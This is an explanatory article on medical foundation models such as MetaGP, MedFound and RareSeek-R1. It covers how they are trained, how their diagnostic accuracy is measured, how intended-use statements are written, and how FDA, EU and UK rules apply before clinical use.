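# Medical foundation models trained on patient records and literature: assessing diagnostic support before clinical use

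## What these models are and how they are trained

Medical foundation models are large machine-learning models that developers train on a broad body of medical data and then adapt to many tasks, from summarising a hospital stay to proposing a diagnosis. Some are generative language models, which take a written description of a patient and reply in free text, typically with a list of diseases that could explain the findings and an argument for each. Since 2025 several research groups have published record-trained models, which are generative models trained on patients' own files as well as on medical papers and textbooks.

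MetaGP (Meta General Practitioner) came out in April 2025. It has 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and its developers designed it for rare diseases and emergencies, where a doctor may lack the experience or time to think of the right answer. Two other models from the same year are larger. MedFound, a general-purpose medical model, has 176 billion parameters, and RareSeek-R1, which a team based mainly in Guangzhou and Tianjin built for rare diseases, has 70 billion.

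Hospitals have to decide whether doctors may use these models on patients. Published accuracy figures are a poor guide to that decision without some idea of how a model arrives at a diagnosis and where its training data came from.

### Records, diagnoses and next words

An electronic health record (EHR) is a patient's digital file. *Foundation Models Meet Medical Image Interpretation*, a survey of the field, divides EHR data into structured (demographics, diagnoses, operations, vital signs, drugs) and unstructured (mostly clinicians' notes and images). It describes the data as noisy, irregularly sampled and full of gaps. A clinic may measure a patient's potassium four times in one day and then not again for three years, and the file rarely shows whether anyone considered it in between.

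*A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the clinical notes used to build RareSeek-R1. They are fairly typical, with a chief complaint (the patient's reason for coming, in a line or so), a history of the present illness, a family history, a physical examination, specialists' assessments and test results. From a record like this, a doctor builds a differential diagnosis, the ranked list of conditions that could explain the findings, and reorders it as results arrive. For a fourteen-year-old with jaundice and raised liver enzymes, viral hepatitis might head the list, with a drug reaction and autoimmune hepatitis below it. Wilson disease, an inherited disorder in which copper builds up in the liver and brain, might be near the bottom. A low blood level of ceruloplasmin, the protein that carries copper, would move it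 sharply up.

A generative language model produces its list differently. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next in the text. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. Pretraining minimises the average of −log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) over every position i in the text. Nobody has to label the text. If many notes and papers mention low ceruloplasmin shortly before "Wilson disease", the parameters come to encode the link.

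To answer a question, the model repeats the same step. It starts from the case description x, picks a first token, appends it, picks the next, and so on, so that the probability of a whole answer is a product:

p(w₁, …, wₙ | x) = p(w₁ | x) × p(w₂ | x, w₁) × … × p(wₙ | x, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

These models usually choose their output partly at random, so the same case can produce different lists of diagnoses on different runs. The model card for a public download of MedFound lists randomness as one reason MedFound's developers do not guarantee the output.

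It is tempting to treat these numbers as the chance that the patient has the disease. That chance obeys a different formula, Bayes' rule:

P(disease | findings) = P(findings | disease) × P(disease) / P(findings)

P(disease) is how common the disease is among the patients at a given clinic. Next-token training never estimates it for the place where the model will run. The same note produces the same probabilities at a village practice and at a national liver centre, although Wilson disease is far likelier at the liver centre. The model also splits its probability between "Wilson disease" and "hepatolenticular degeneration", which are two names for the same illness. When a model writes out its reasoning before its answer, the final token follows several paragraphs that already argue for it, so its probability can be close to 1 whether or not the argument was sound. A sentence such as "I am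 90% confident" is also generated text. Token probabilities may still carry some information about which answers to trust, but only a test of calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of right answers, can establish how much.

### MetaGP, step by step

According to *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)* (Fahad, Rabbi and colleagues, 2025), a review of fifteen studies, MetaGP's developers started from Alibaba's general-purpose model Qwen-1.5 32B. *Clinical decision support using pseudo-notes from multiple streams of EHR data* describes this approach as one of two general paradigms in the field. It starts with a widely available language model and adds clinical text, keeping the base model's general reasoning ability.

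The next step was to continue pretraining on medical text. Fahad and colleagues report the amounts in their summary of the MetaGP study. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

| Source | Documents | Tokens | Share of tokens | Tokens per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | 8 million | 14.8 billion | 21% | about 1,850 |
| Academic papers | 5.4 million | 48 billion | 67% | about 8,900 |
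| Medical textbooks | 15,731 | 8.6 billion | 12% | about 547,000 |

MetaGP's training text totals 71.4 billion tokens. The 8 million patient records outnumber the published papers but supply only about a fifth of the text. Every token counts equally in the training objective, so unless the developers reweighted the sources, the papers had more than three times as much influence on MetaGP's parameters as the records did.

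Combining clinical notes with biomedical literature was fairly new. The preprint *Me-LLaMA*, which introduced another medical model, compared earlier medical language models and found only one that had used clinical notes and none that had used both. Me-LLaMA's own corpus had 129 billion tokens, and the largest earlier corpus in the comparison had 79 billion, so MetaGP's corpus is of ordinary size for the field. All of these are small compared with the general text used to train a modern base model, which typically has trillions of tokens.

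A pretrained model continues documents, so given an exam question, it might continue with another question instead of an answer. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on chosen examples of the task, teaches it to answer. For MetaGP, Fahad and colleagues list about 630,000 records of rare diseases and emergencies, three sets of medical questions and answers (PubMedQA, MedQA and MedMCQA), a set of general conversations and a set of worked reasoning examples. It is unclear from their table whether the 630,000 records are a subset of the 8 million. If so, the developers used about 8% of the 8 million records again in fine-tuning.

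Finally, MetaGP was trained on about 600,000 chest X-rays and 24,000 CT scans to draft radiology reports. In the usual design, a separate network converts each image into a sequence of vectors, which the language model processes alongside the text tokens. The training data included 25 X-rays for every CT scan, so there is no reason to expect the model to be equally good at both.

### MedFound and RareSeek-R1

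Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A generalist medical language model for disease diagnosis assistance*, pretrained MedFound on medical text and real clinical records, as MetaGP's developers did, and then put more of their effort into the model's reasoning. They fine-tuned it on chains of thought, which are written-out steps from findings to diagnosis, and obtained these by self-bootstrapping. In this kind of method, a model drafts reasoning for cases whose diagnosis is known, and developers train it further on drafts that pass a check, so doctors don't have to write thousands of examples. Wang, Liu and colleagues then used preference alignment to bring MedFound's answers into line with standard clinical practice. In preference alignment, developers take pairs of answers to the same case, one better than the other by some clinical standard, and adjust the model's parameters to make the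 better answer more probable.

Yang and colleagues built RareSeek-R1 from a 70-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason step by step from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. They fine-tuned it on 149,341 texts about rare diseases, about 500 million tokens in total, which is less than a hundredth of MetaGP's medical corpus. The texts were 48,852 patient records, 35,722 textbook and guideline entries, 30,101 published case reports and 34,666 synthetic cases. They then trained it on 17,477 reasoning chains.

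To keep costs down, the developers used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original parameter matrix W and learns a small correction, the product of two thin matrices B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. For an 8,000 by 8,000 matrix, which holds 64 million numbers, a rank-16 correction needs only 256,000. This specialises the model but leaves most of the base model's behaviour, good and bad, in place.

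The final step added retrieval, which means fetching documents or database entries and giving them to the model along with the question. RareSeek-R1 retrieves from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, which connects diseases, physical findings, genes and 635,439 genetic variants. The software converts the patient's findings and variants into standard identifiers, looks up the diseases connected to them in the graph, and ranks the results, giving distinctive findings more weight than vague ones. It then adds the relevant part of the graph to the model's input.

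### What each ingredient teaches and distorts

Patient records are the only training source that shows illness as it appears on a ward, with abbreviations, incomplete histories, normal results beside abnormal ones, and ordinary cases that are rarely published. They also preserve clinicians' mistakes, because the model is trained to predict the next token of a note whether or not the note is correct. Suppose a doctor wrote "gastroenteritis" for a child who had appendicitis, and the parents took the child to another hospital the next day. The first hospital's record still ends with gastroenteritis, and the model learns to associate that diagnosis with the child's history. The records also reflect local habits. If a hospital seldom tests for a disease, the disease will appear in few of its notes and rarely in the model's output.

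Some information is lost before training starts. *A multimodal generative model for structured and unstructured electronic health records* points out that turning numerical data into text risks losing timing and quantity. A plain list of results can obscure whether a patient's creatinine doubled in two days or over five years, and the two mean quite different things.

Developers can clean the records by removing uncertain diagnoses. Yang and colleagues kept a file only if the discharge summary stated the rare disease explicitly and the responsible clinician, a specialist, or a multidisciplinary review had corroborated it. Reviewers checked a random 5% by hand and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.91 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce). But this filter removes patients whose doctors never became sure, the ones for whom a ward would most like a second opinion. Yang and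 colleagues also concede that their labels mostly reflect clinical judgement, without molecular confirmation of the cause.

The 48,852 patients left after selection have an average age of 3.8 years and cover 263 diseases. All of them have a rare disease, so their records do not show that most children with a fever and a rash have a common virus. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RareSeek-R1 has no explicit way to exclude common diseases and that this may lead it to miss rare ones. The opposite error, diagnosing a common illness as a rare disease, seems at least as likely, but their test sets cannot be used to detect it because they contain only rare-disease patients.

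Papers and textbooks cover more diseases than any single hospital's records can. RareSeek-R1's textbook and guideline entries cover 6,820 rare diseases, about 26 times as many as its patient records do. However, journals publish cases because they are unusual. Yang and colleagues found theirs by searching for rare-disease names together with "case report" in the title, and ended up with one published report for every 1.6 real patients, a ratio unrelated to what any clinic sees. Case reports are also tidy because their writers already know the diagnosis when they choose which findings to include. MetaGP, which took two-thirds of its medical text from papers, must have some of the same bias, though presumably only a minority of its 5.4 million papers describe single patients.

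Synthetic cases can be used to train a model on diseases for which hardly any patient records exist. Yang and colleagues generated such cases by combining the findings that reference databases list for a disease and adding random unrelated findings as distractors. Each case is a shuffled list that doesn't show how the disease develops over time. The distractors are also unrealistic, because unrelated findings in real patients are not random. For example, a child seen in January often has a cough.

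Clinicians wrote 500 of the reasoning chains used to train RareSeek-R1, and DeepSeek-R1 generated 20,000 more. Another language model, GPT-4o, screened the generated chains, experts reviewed the ones that looked doubtful, and 16,977 remained, so 97% of the final set was machine-written. This is a concern because, according to Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 was given the correct diagnosis and the relevant guideline when it generated the chains. Reasoning towards a known answer tends to leave out the wrong turns that a doctor has to recognise and correct. The training prompts also paired each patient with the relevant guideline. If that means the guideline for the patient's own disease, RareSeek-R1 was trained with a hint that would not be available on a ward.

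Both training stages seem to help. Yang and colleagues put a range of general and medical models through them and averaged the results. Training on rare-disease texts raised accuracy by 11.8% on records from the hospitals that had supplied the training data, by 9.6% on records from other hospitals and by 4.4% on public cases that only list findings. Training on reasoning chains then added 9.5%, 7.9% and 3.9%, respectively. The gains were smaller when the test material looked less like the training material, which suggests that the models partly learned a style of documentation.

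Retrieval, by contrast, does not change the model's parameters. Hospital staff can update a graph when geneticists describe a new disease, without retraining anything, and can inspect the facts it returned. In Yang and colleagues' tests, retrieval raised the share of correct first guesses by 2 percentage points when the model had only the patient's notes, and by almost 20 when it also had a shortlist of the patient's genetic variants. A query about a specific variant has a precise answer, while one about developmental delay and seizures returns many diseases.

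### Models that forecast coded events

A separate family of models, also called foundation models, learns from millions of records but predicts coded events instead of writing diagnoses in prose. Its tokens are events such as diagnosis codes, prescriptions and laboratory results, arranged in order of time. Renc (2025), in *Foundation Model for Electronic Health Records*, presents ETHOS, which treats a patient's history as a timeline of tokens and, according to *CEHR-XGPT* (2025), makes predictions without training for the specific task. CoMET, from *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, learned from 115 billion events in the records of 118 million patients and generates one event after another to simulate how a patient's health might change. Repeating the simulation gives an estimate of risk. If 30 of 1,000 simulated futures contain a heart attack, the estimate is 3%. According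 to Diagnostics World News (2025), Delphi-2M uses the international ICD-10 disease codes and estimates disease burden up to 20 years ahead. Hospital staff can compare the numbers these systems produce with what later happened to patients. However, forecasting which codes will appear in a patient's record is a different task from explaining the patient's current symptoms, and we can learn little about one family of models from evidence about the other.

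### Four measures of accuracy

Sensitivity and specificity apply to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model flags a patient for a particular disease. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the model does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, which is what a doctor looking at an alert wants to know. In a group of 100,000 patients, a disease that affects 1 in 2,000, the usual upper limit for calling a disease rare, would affect 50 people.

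| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Do not have it | 3,998 | 95,952 | 99,950 |
| Total | 4,043 | 95,957 | 100,000 |

Sensitivity here is 45/50, or 90%, and specificity is 95,952/99,950, or 96%. But positive predictive value is 45/4,043, about 1.1%, so roughly 89 of every 90 alerts are false. In a referral clinic where one patient in ten has the disease, the same model's positive predictive value would be 71%.

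Some papers use other names for the same quantities. Precision is positive predictive value, recall is sensitivity, and F1 is an average of the two that drops steeply if either is low. Fahad and colleagues list all of these for MetaGP, along with grading by physicians and ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference text's wording a generated text reproduces in order. ROUGE-L alone is a poor measure for radiology reports, because a report that differs from the reference only by omitting the "no" from "no pneumothorax" (air around a collapsed lung) would score almost perfectly.

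The common measure for a ranked list of diagnoses is top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k suggestions. If a model ranks the correct diagnosis first, third and seventh in three cases and omits it in a fourth, its top-1 accuracy is 25%, its top-3 accuracy is 50% and its top-10 accuracy is 75%. Top-k accuracy does not measure false alarms, because every test case has a disease to find.

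RareSeek-R1's score depends on what counts as a match. The model could list up to 20 candidate diagnoses per case. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract the disease names from its answers, then converted them to codes from Orphanet, a catalogue of rare diseases. Their strict count requires the exact code. A looser one also accepts the parent category, so "cryoglobulinemic vasculitis" counts as a match for mixed cryoglobulinemia type II. The scoring left out names with no Orphanet code. Most common illnesses have none, so a wrong diagnosis of a common illness could top the list without being counted.

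## Defining the intended use and the rules that apply to it

Assessment starts with an intended-use statement, a short written description of what the software does, for whom and on which patients, because nobody can judge a published score without knowing where the model will be used. RareSeek-R1's score, for example, leaves out common illnesses. That does little harm if the model will only see children whom several doctors have already examined without finding an answer, but it would make the score nearly worthless in a general practice, where most children with a rash have a virus.

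A usable statement of intended use specifies who reads the output, when they read it, which patients it concerns, what information is available, what the reader does next, and what harm each kind of error causes. "Assists doctors with diagnosis" is too vague to limit how a model is used, and would fit MetaGP, MedFound and RareSeek-R1 equally well.

Intended-use statements written for regulators tend to cover only part of what a hospital needs to know. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published one for a glucose-monitoring programme from Dexcom, a maker of glucose sensors, in *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026). The statement lists the users (patients in a particular Medicare payment scheme, their clinicians and their caregivers) and describes the programme as an "aid in the screening for prediabetes and type 2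 diabetes". It leaves out what a patient should do about a positive screen and the consequences of a wrong one.

### Two statements for one model

MetaGP's two purposes, rare diseases and emergencies, are different uses, so a hospital that wants both has to write two statements and assess the model twice. The first might read:

> The software gives clinical geneticists and paediatricians at a rare-disease referral clinic a list of up to ten conditions to consider before a patient's first appointment. It is for referred children who have no diagnosis and are not acutely ill. It reads the referral letter, earlier notes and laboratory reports as text, plus a shortlist of genetic variants if the laboratory has issued one. It does not read images or raw sequencing data. The specialist compares the list with their own and decides whether to order a test. The software does not rule out any disease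 or recommend treatment.

The second might read:

The software warns triage nurses in an emergency department that a patient may have an acute aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. It is for adults who walk in with chest, back or abdominal pain, and it runs within ten minutes of their arrival. It uses the patient's age, sex and complaint, the nurse's note and one set of vital signs. Blood results, heart tracings and scans are not yet available. After a warning, a senior doctor sees the patient immediately. The absence of a warning never lowers the urgency the nurse has chosen.

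The harms belong in the statement too, and a table is the easiest place to compare them.

| | Rare-disease list | Triage warning |
|---|---|---|
| The software misses the condition | The specialists still have their own list, but the diagnosis may come months late. For a treatable illness such as Wilson disease, that can mean lasting damage. | The patient sits in the waiting room and may die within hours. |
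| The software suggests a condition the patient does not have | The child has an unnecessary test and the family has weeks of worry. | A senior doctor leaves another patient. After many false warnings, staff respond more slowly. |
| When somebody would notice | When a test comes back negative, or at a later appointment. | Often only when the patient collapses. |

### How the wording fixes the evidence

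Each clause determines which published results apply. The phrase "if the laboratory has issued one" matters because retrieval helped RareSeek-R1 far more when the model had a shortlist of variants than when it had notes alone. A clinic that sees most children before sequencing should therefore expect something close to the smaller gain. The phrase "up to ten conditions" excludes any score that gives credit for a correct diagnosis RareSeek-R1 ranked eighteenth, since the software would not show it.

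The patient group also matters. The patient records used to train RareSeek-R1 came largely from young children, so there is little reason to assume that it would do as well in an adult clinic. The time of use matters too and is easier to overlook. Testing the model on complete discharge summaries does not support using it for the triage warning, because those summaries have not been written at triage.

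The harms determine how cautious the software should be. Let p be the probability that a patient has a dissection, given what the nurse knows. Let M be the harm of missing it and F the harm of a needless warning. A warning does more good than harm when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M).

If the department's senior doctors judge a missed dissection to be 500 times as bad as a needless urgent review, the software should warn whenever p exceeds 1/501, or about 0.2%. Suppose 100 adults a day arrive with this kind of pain, 1 in 1,000 of them has a dissection, and the software's specificity is 90%. The department would get about ten false warnings a day, or roughly 100 for every patient with a dissection. By the doctors' own valuation, that is worthwhile. But nurses may stop acting on the warnings after so many false ones, and that would change F and M.

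Top-k accuracy is not useful for evaluating the triage warning, which concerns a single condition and should be measured by sensitivity and specificity. It is a reasonable first measure for the specialist list, because an extra name takes a geneticist a few seconds to consider unless she orders a test for it.

### When decision support is a medical device in the United States

The same wording helps to decide whether the software is legally a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary, traces the rule to the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, in which Congress took some software out of the definition of a device. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

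1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns and signals from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, about a patient or in general (guidelines, for example).
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
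4. The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, and so does not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA gives its current reading of these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated 29 January. That guidance replaced a 6 January version, which had replaced the 2022 guidance. Most legal commentary describes the 6 January version.

The best-known change concerns software that gives one recommendation instead of several. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA will now exercise enforcement discretion over such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This means the agency chooses not to enforce a requirement that still exists, so the FDA could later reverse the policy without a new law.

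MetaGP fails the first criterion because it can read chest X-rays and CT scans. A hospital that switched that function off and gave the model only text would have a better case. This is why the specialist-clinic statement excludes images and raw sequencing data. A laboratory's written shortlist of variants looks like medical information, while the raw output of a sequencing machine looks more like a signal. A developer should check this with the FDA.

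The rare-disease list probably meets the third criterion. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in regulatory compliance, includes prioritised lists of diagnostic options among the functions that typically do. The fourth criterion is harder for any generative model to meet. A specialist can check each finding the model cites against the child's file and open the linked sources, but she can't check why the model ranked Wilson disease above autoimmune hepatitis. The model's written argument is also generated text and may not reflect the calculation that produced the ranking. A knowledge graph like RareSeek-R1's helps more with the facts than with the ranking. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether that is enough to meet the criterion, so a clinic should get the developer's legal reasoning in writing.

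The triage warning has a much weaker case for exemption. It gives a single output, and the new leniency covers single outputs only if the software meets the other criteria. The fourth criterion requires that the clinician be able to review the basis of a warning, which a nurse with a queue and ten minutes cannot realistically do. The warning also directs her actions, whereas exempt software, in the CITI Program's summary of the FDA's position, informs a clinician's judgement without directing it. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* calls the FDA's activity in January a significant shift, while Covington finds that the agency kept its overall approach. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* notes subtle changes on time-critical software, so the developer of an emergency tool should check the current wording before claiming an exemption.

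Dexcom's products illustrate how a company's claims about a product affect its regulation. According to MedTech Dive, a trade news site, Dexcom added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter sensors in 2024 that gives personalised wellness recommendations, and said the feature needed no FDA submission. Dexcom's programme in the FDA's pilot also gives users insights from AI, but the company intends it to help screen for diabetes, and the FDA is treating it as a device.

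### The discussion paper of 18 August 2026

Existing rules assume that a reviewer can test a device's main inputs and outputs in advance. A language model, however, accepts any text and can give different answers to the same question. In August 2026 the FDA asked for advice on this problem in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The document is neither draft nor final guidance, and the FDA expressly leaves open whether existing law would let the agency do what the document describes.

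*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes a grid with two axes. The first is how independently the software acts, and it has four levels: non-directive information, information that directs an action, action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The second is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Lenz, a regulatory specialist, compares the grid to ISO 14971, the standard for managing device risk, which combines the likelihood and severity of harm in much the same way. In the grid, less oversight makes harm more likely, and the second axis reflects how severe it would be.

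Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports FDA examples that are more informative than the labels. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high-risk, although both only provide information. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks as less risky than starting orders for a clot-dissolving drug in a stroke.

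On this grid, the specialist list is non-directive, and its consequences are moderate, or worse for treatable diseases. The triage warning directs an action and has severe consequences. Who uses the software also matters. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is asking whether it should treat software for generalists differently from software for specialists, who are better able to spot a bad answer.

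Wording alone cannot move a product to a safer part of the grid. The FDA still considers an instruction to be an instruction when "talk to your doctor" is added to it. Similarly, the rule in the triage statement against lowering the nurse's chosen urgency matters only if the software enforces it, for example by showing nothing when there is no warning. A chat window would create another difficulty, because a geneticist who asks a few follow-up questions can turn a list of ten conditions into advice to start a drug. The FDA proposes to judge such software on realistic conversations instead of single answers.

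### Tests modelled on medical training

The FDA suggests evaluating generative devices in stages, much as junior doctors pass exams, practise under supervision and face later review rather than being tested on every patient they might meet. The first stage would be laboratory benchmarks and the second would be clinical confirmation. Both would test the finished product as users will encounter it, including its instructions, retrieval and screen layout, and not the underlying model alone. The published figures for MetaGP therefore could not replace tests of any product a hospital builds around it.

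Innolitics lists ten benchmark elements. They cover safety, clinical proficiency, generalisability and, for software that carries out several steps by itself, agentic conduct. Five of them look like this when applied to the two statements (the cases are invented):

| FDA's element | Rare-disease list | Triage warning |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger and escalating | A referral letter mentions that the child has become drowsy since Monday. The software should tell the clinic to ring the family today. | The software should warn about a dissection that looks like back strain, without warning about every sore back. |
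| Staying within scope | A user asks for a drug dose. The software should decline. | A nurse enters a twelve-year-old. The software should say that it is for adults. |
| Calibration and deferral | The letter is two lines long. The software should ask for the examination findings before it ranks anything. | Nobody has taken the blood pressure. The screen should read "not assessed", since a blank would look reassuring. |
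| Robustness | Ten runs on the same letter, with the findings in a different order, should give nearly the same top five. | "CP rad to back" and "chest pain going through to the back" should give the same result. |
| Performance in subgroups | Accuracy should hold up for families whose letters came through a translator. | Accuracy should hold up for women and for older patients with little pain. |

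Over-refusal and over-escalation count as failures too. Software that sends everyone to a senior doctor would catch every dissection and be useless.

The FDA also wants graders to be independent of both the applicant and the model's developer, and it would apply the same standard to a language model used as a grader. GPT-4o extracted the disease names used to score RareSeek-R1, but it had also screened some of the model's training material. This overlap may not have affected the score, since extracting names is a narrow task, but a reviewer applying the FDA's principle would want a grader that had no part in the training.

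Clinical confirmation comes in five forms, in rising order of rigour and patient exposure: retrospective tests on real patients' data, a silent run (which the FDA calls shadow deployment), tests with actors playing patients, clinicians adjudicating real cases, and a prospective study. The FDA says that not every device would need a prospective study. The specialist list might reasonably stop at adjudicated cases and an experiment with geneticists. The triage warning needs a silent run followed by a prospective study, because retrospective data can't show whether a nurse would have acted on it. Where there is no single correct answer, the agency suggests comparing the software with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. The choice matters for rare diseases, because a median paediatrician may never have seen the condition and is therefore easy to outperform.

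Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the grid does not settle which functions are devices, how much evidence each region of it requires, or how it relates to the three existing device classes (I for low risk, II for moderate, III for high). Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published a comparable paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance documents followed years later. Lenz makes the more basic objection that acceptance criteria should come from the design requirements, but the FDA does not discuss how a developer should write requirements for software whose outputs vary.

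### Less proof before sale, more monitoring after

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a generative device reaches the market if the company monitors it closely afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions and so has an interest in cheaper ones, calls this the most important idea in the paper. It argues that a study before launch measures one version of a model on one population, while monitoring catches failures nobody predicted. Lenz notes that the device centre has endorsed a similar trade-off in earlier guidance but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make it.

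The argument is strong for common conditions, where errors accumulate quickly enough to measure, but much weaker for the diseases MetaGP is meant for. With the numbers used above, the emergency department would see one dissection every ten days, so it would take about 300 days to see 30. If the software's true sensitivity were 70% instead of the advertised 90%, it would miss about nine of those patients instead of three. The department would take most of a year to discover this, and some patients would die in the meantime, whereas a test on a few hundred stored cases could have revealed the problem beforehand. Pooling data across many hospitals would shorten the wait, but only if someone collects the data. The later discussion of local release covers monitoring methods.

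Updates to a model make it harder to regulate. MetaGP was built from Alibaba's Qwen, and a company that rents a model from another firm may not control when it changes. The FDA is considering predetermined change control plans, under which it would approve certain future changes in advance. It has also suggested a voluntary master file, through which the developer of the underlying model would give the agency confidential details that device makers could cite without seeing.

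### What the FDA has let through so far

By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use AI. A spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive that none of them used generative AI. A few generative devices had breakthrough designation, which gives a company closer contact with reviewers but does not allow it to sell the device. They included two features that interpret chest X-rays and draft the report, a task MetaGP was also trained to do.

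The claim needs some qualification. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that the company UpDoc announced in June 2026 that it had the first clearance for medical software with a patient-facing language model. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM Medical Device* finds that the clearance is narrower than that description suggests. The software talks to patients, logs their blood glucose, meals and symptoms, and carries out insulin instructions that a physician has fully specified. The language model does not decide the dose. That may be why the department does not count the software as generative, though this depends on the definition. Either way, the clearance sets no precedent for software that proposes diagnoses.

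Some generative products are reaching patients without authorisation, with the FDA's agreement. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* lets a US manufacturer whose device treats patients under a new Medicare payment scheme ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements, including premarket authorisation and, potentially, the rules on informed consent and ethics review. In return, the manufacturer collects data on how patients fare, and the FDA expects it to apply for authorisation later. The agency plans to take about ten manufacturers in each of four areas. Four had joined by 21 August, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*. One, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy through an AI voice agent to Medicare patients with depression or anxiety.

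The FDA says it has not yet evaluated the effectiveness of these devices for the uses in the pilot, so a hospital should not take participation as a sign that a product works. The pilot covers outpatient treatment of conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic muscle and joint pain, and depression, and it excludes devices with a potential for serious risk. It is therefore not a route for either of the two statements above.

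### Who answers for a wrong diagnosis

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, and the advice varied widely. Provider groups wanted the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, explains that these groups see the makers as best equipped to evaluate the tools. Their argument has considerable merit, because a ward doctor can't inspect 8 million training records and gains little from software if everything it produces must be double-checked.

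On the other hand, only the hospital, not the developer, knows which patients it has, and the same model's alerts can be mostly right in a referral clinic and almost all false in the general population. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, described a sensible division of responsibility to MedTech Dive: vendors should supply products that keep working well, which in her experience does not always happen, and institutions should vet them and use them responsibly.

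An intended-use statement offers a practical way to divide responsibility between the developer and the hospital. If a developer has tested a model's list of suggested diagnoses for referred children and a geneticist uses it on a referred child, the developer has to explain any systematic error. If the hospital's managers give the same list to triage nurses, that use is new and untested, and most of the responsibility should move to the managers. Courts may divide it differently. MedFound's licence restricts the model to research and bars clinical use, so a hospital that used it on patients would breach the licence and bear sole responsibility for any harm.

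The AMA, the largest association of US doctors, has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and leaves room for responsible innovation. This position is compatible with most of what the FDA describes.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples, so that companies with similar products reach similar results. It fears that sharp steps between regions of the grid would tempt manufacturers to design products to fit a boundary instead of to address the risk. It argues that software for patients isn't automatically riskier, and that risk depends on whether adequate safeguards apply before the output influences a clinical decision. It would weigh factors including review by a qualified person and the urgency of the case. It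 also objects to the word "competency" and prefers tests of defined tasks that show where a system is reliable and where it isn't.

The last objection is valid up to a point, since a model that passes a broad medical exam may still be bad at recognising dissections from a nurse's note. But the FDA already says that the choice of tests should depend on the intended use, so the two sides disagree less than their different terms suggest.

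Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. The FDA regulates products and the states license doctors, so a scheme that examines software as if it were a trainee physician doesn't fit neatly into either role. Lenz thinks the proposals for design and testing before sale fit existing processes, but the proposals for monitoring after sale may need new powers. If she is right, accepting less proof in exchange for more monitoring is the part most exposed to a legal challenge, because the FDA could accept less proof at once but might lack the power to enforce the monitoring.

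### The EU, the UK and China

The EU has no general exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) puts software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions in class IIa at least. The class rises to IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to III if it could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. The triage warning would fall in class III. The specialist list would be at least IIa, and a strict assessor could argue for III because late treatment of Wilson disease does permanent damage. An independent body must assess products in all three classes.

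That requirement also makes the software a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act of 2024, which adds duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight. As adopted, the Act applied those duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest, so buyers should check which date is in force when they sign a contract.

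In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which cover software with a medical purpose but long predate generative models. According to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*, British and American officials were still discussing in October 2026 how to develop rules better suited to such products.

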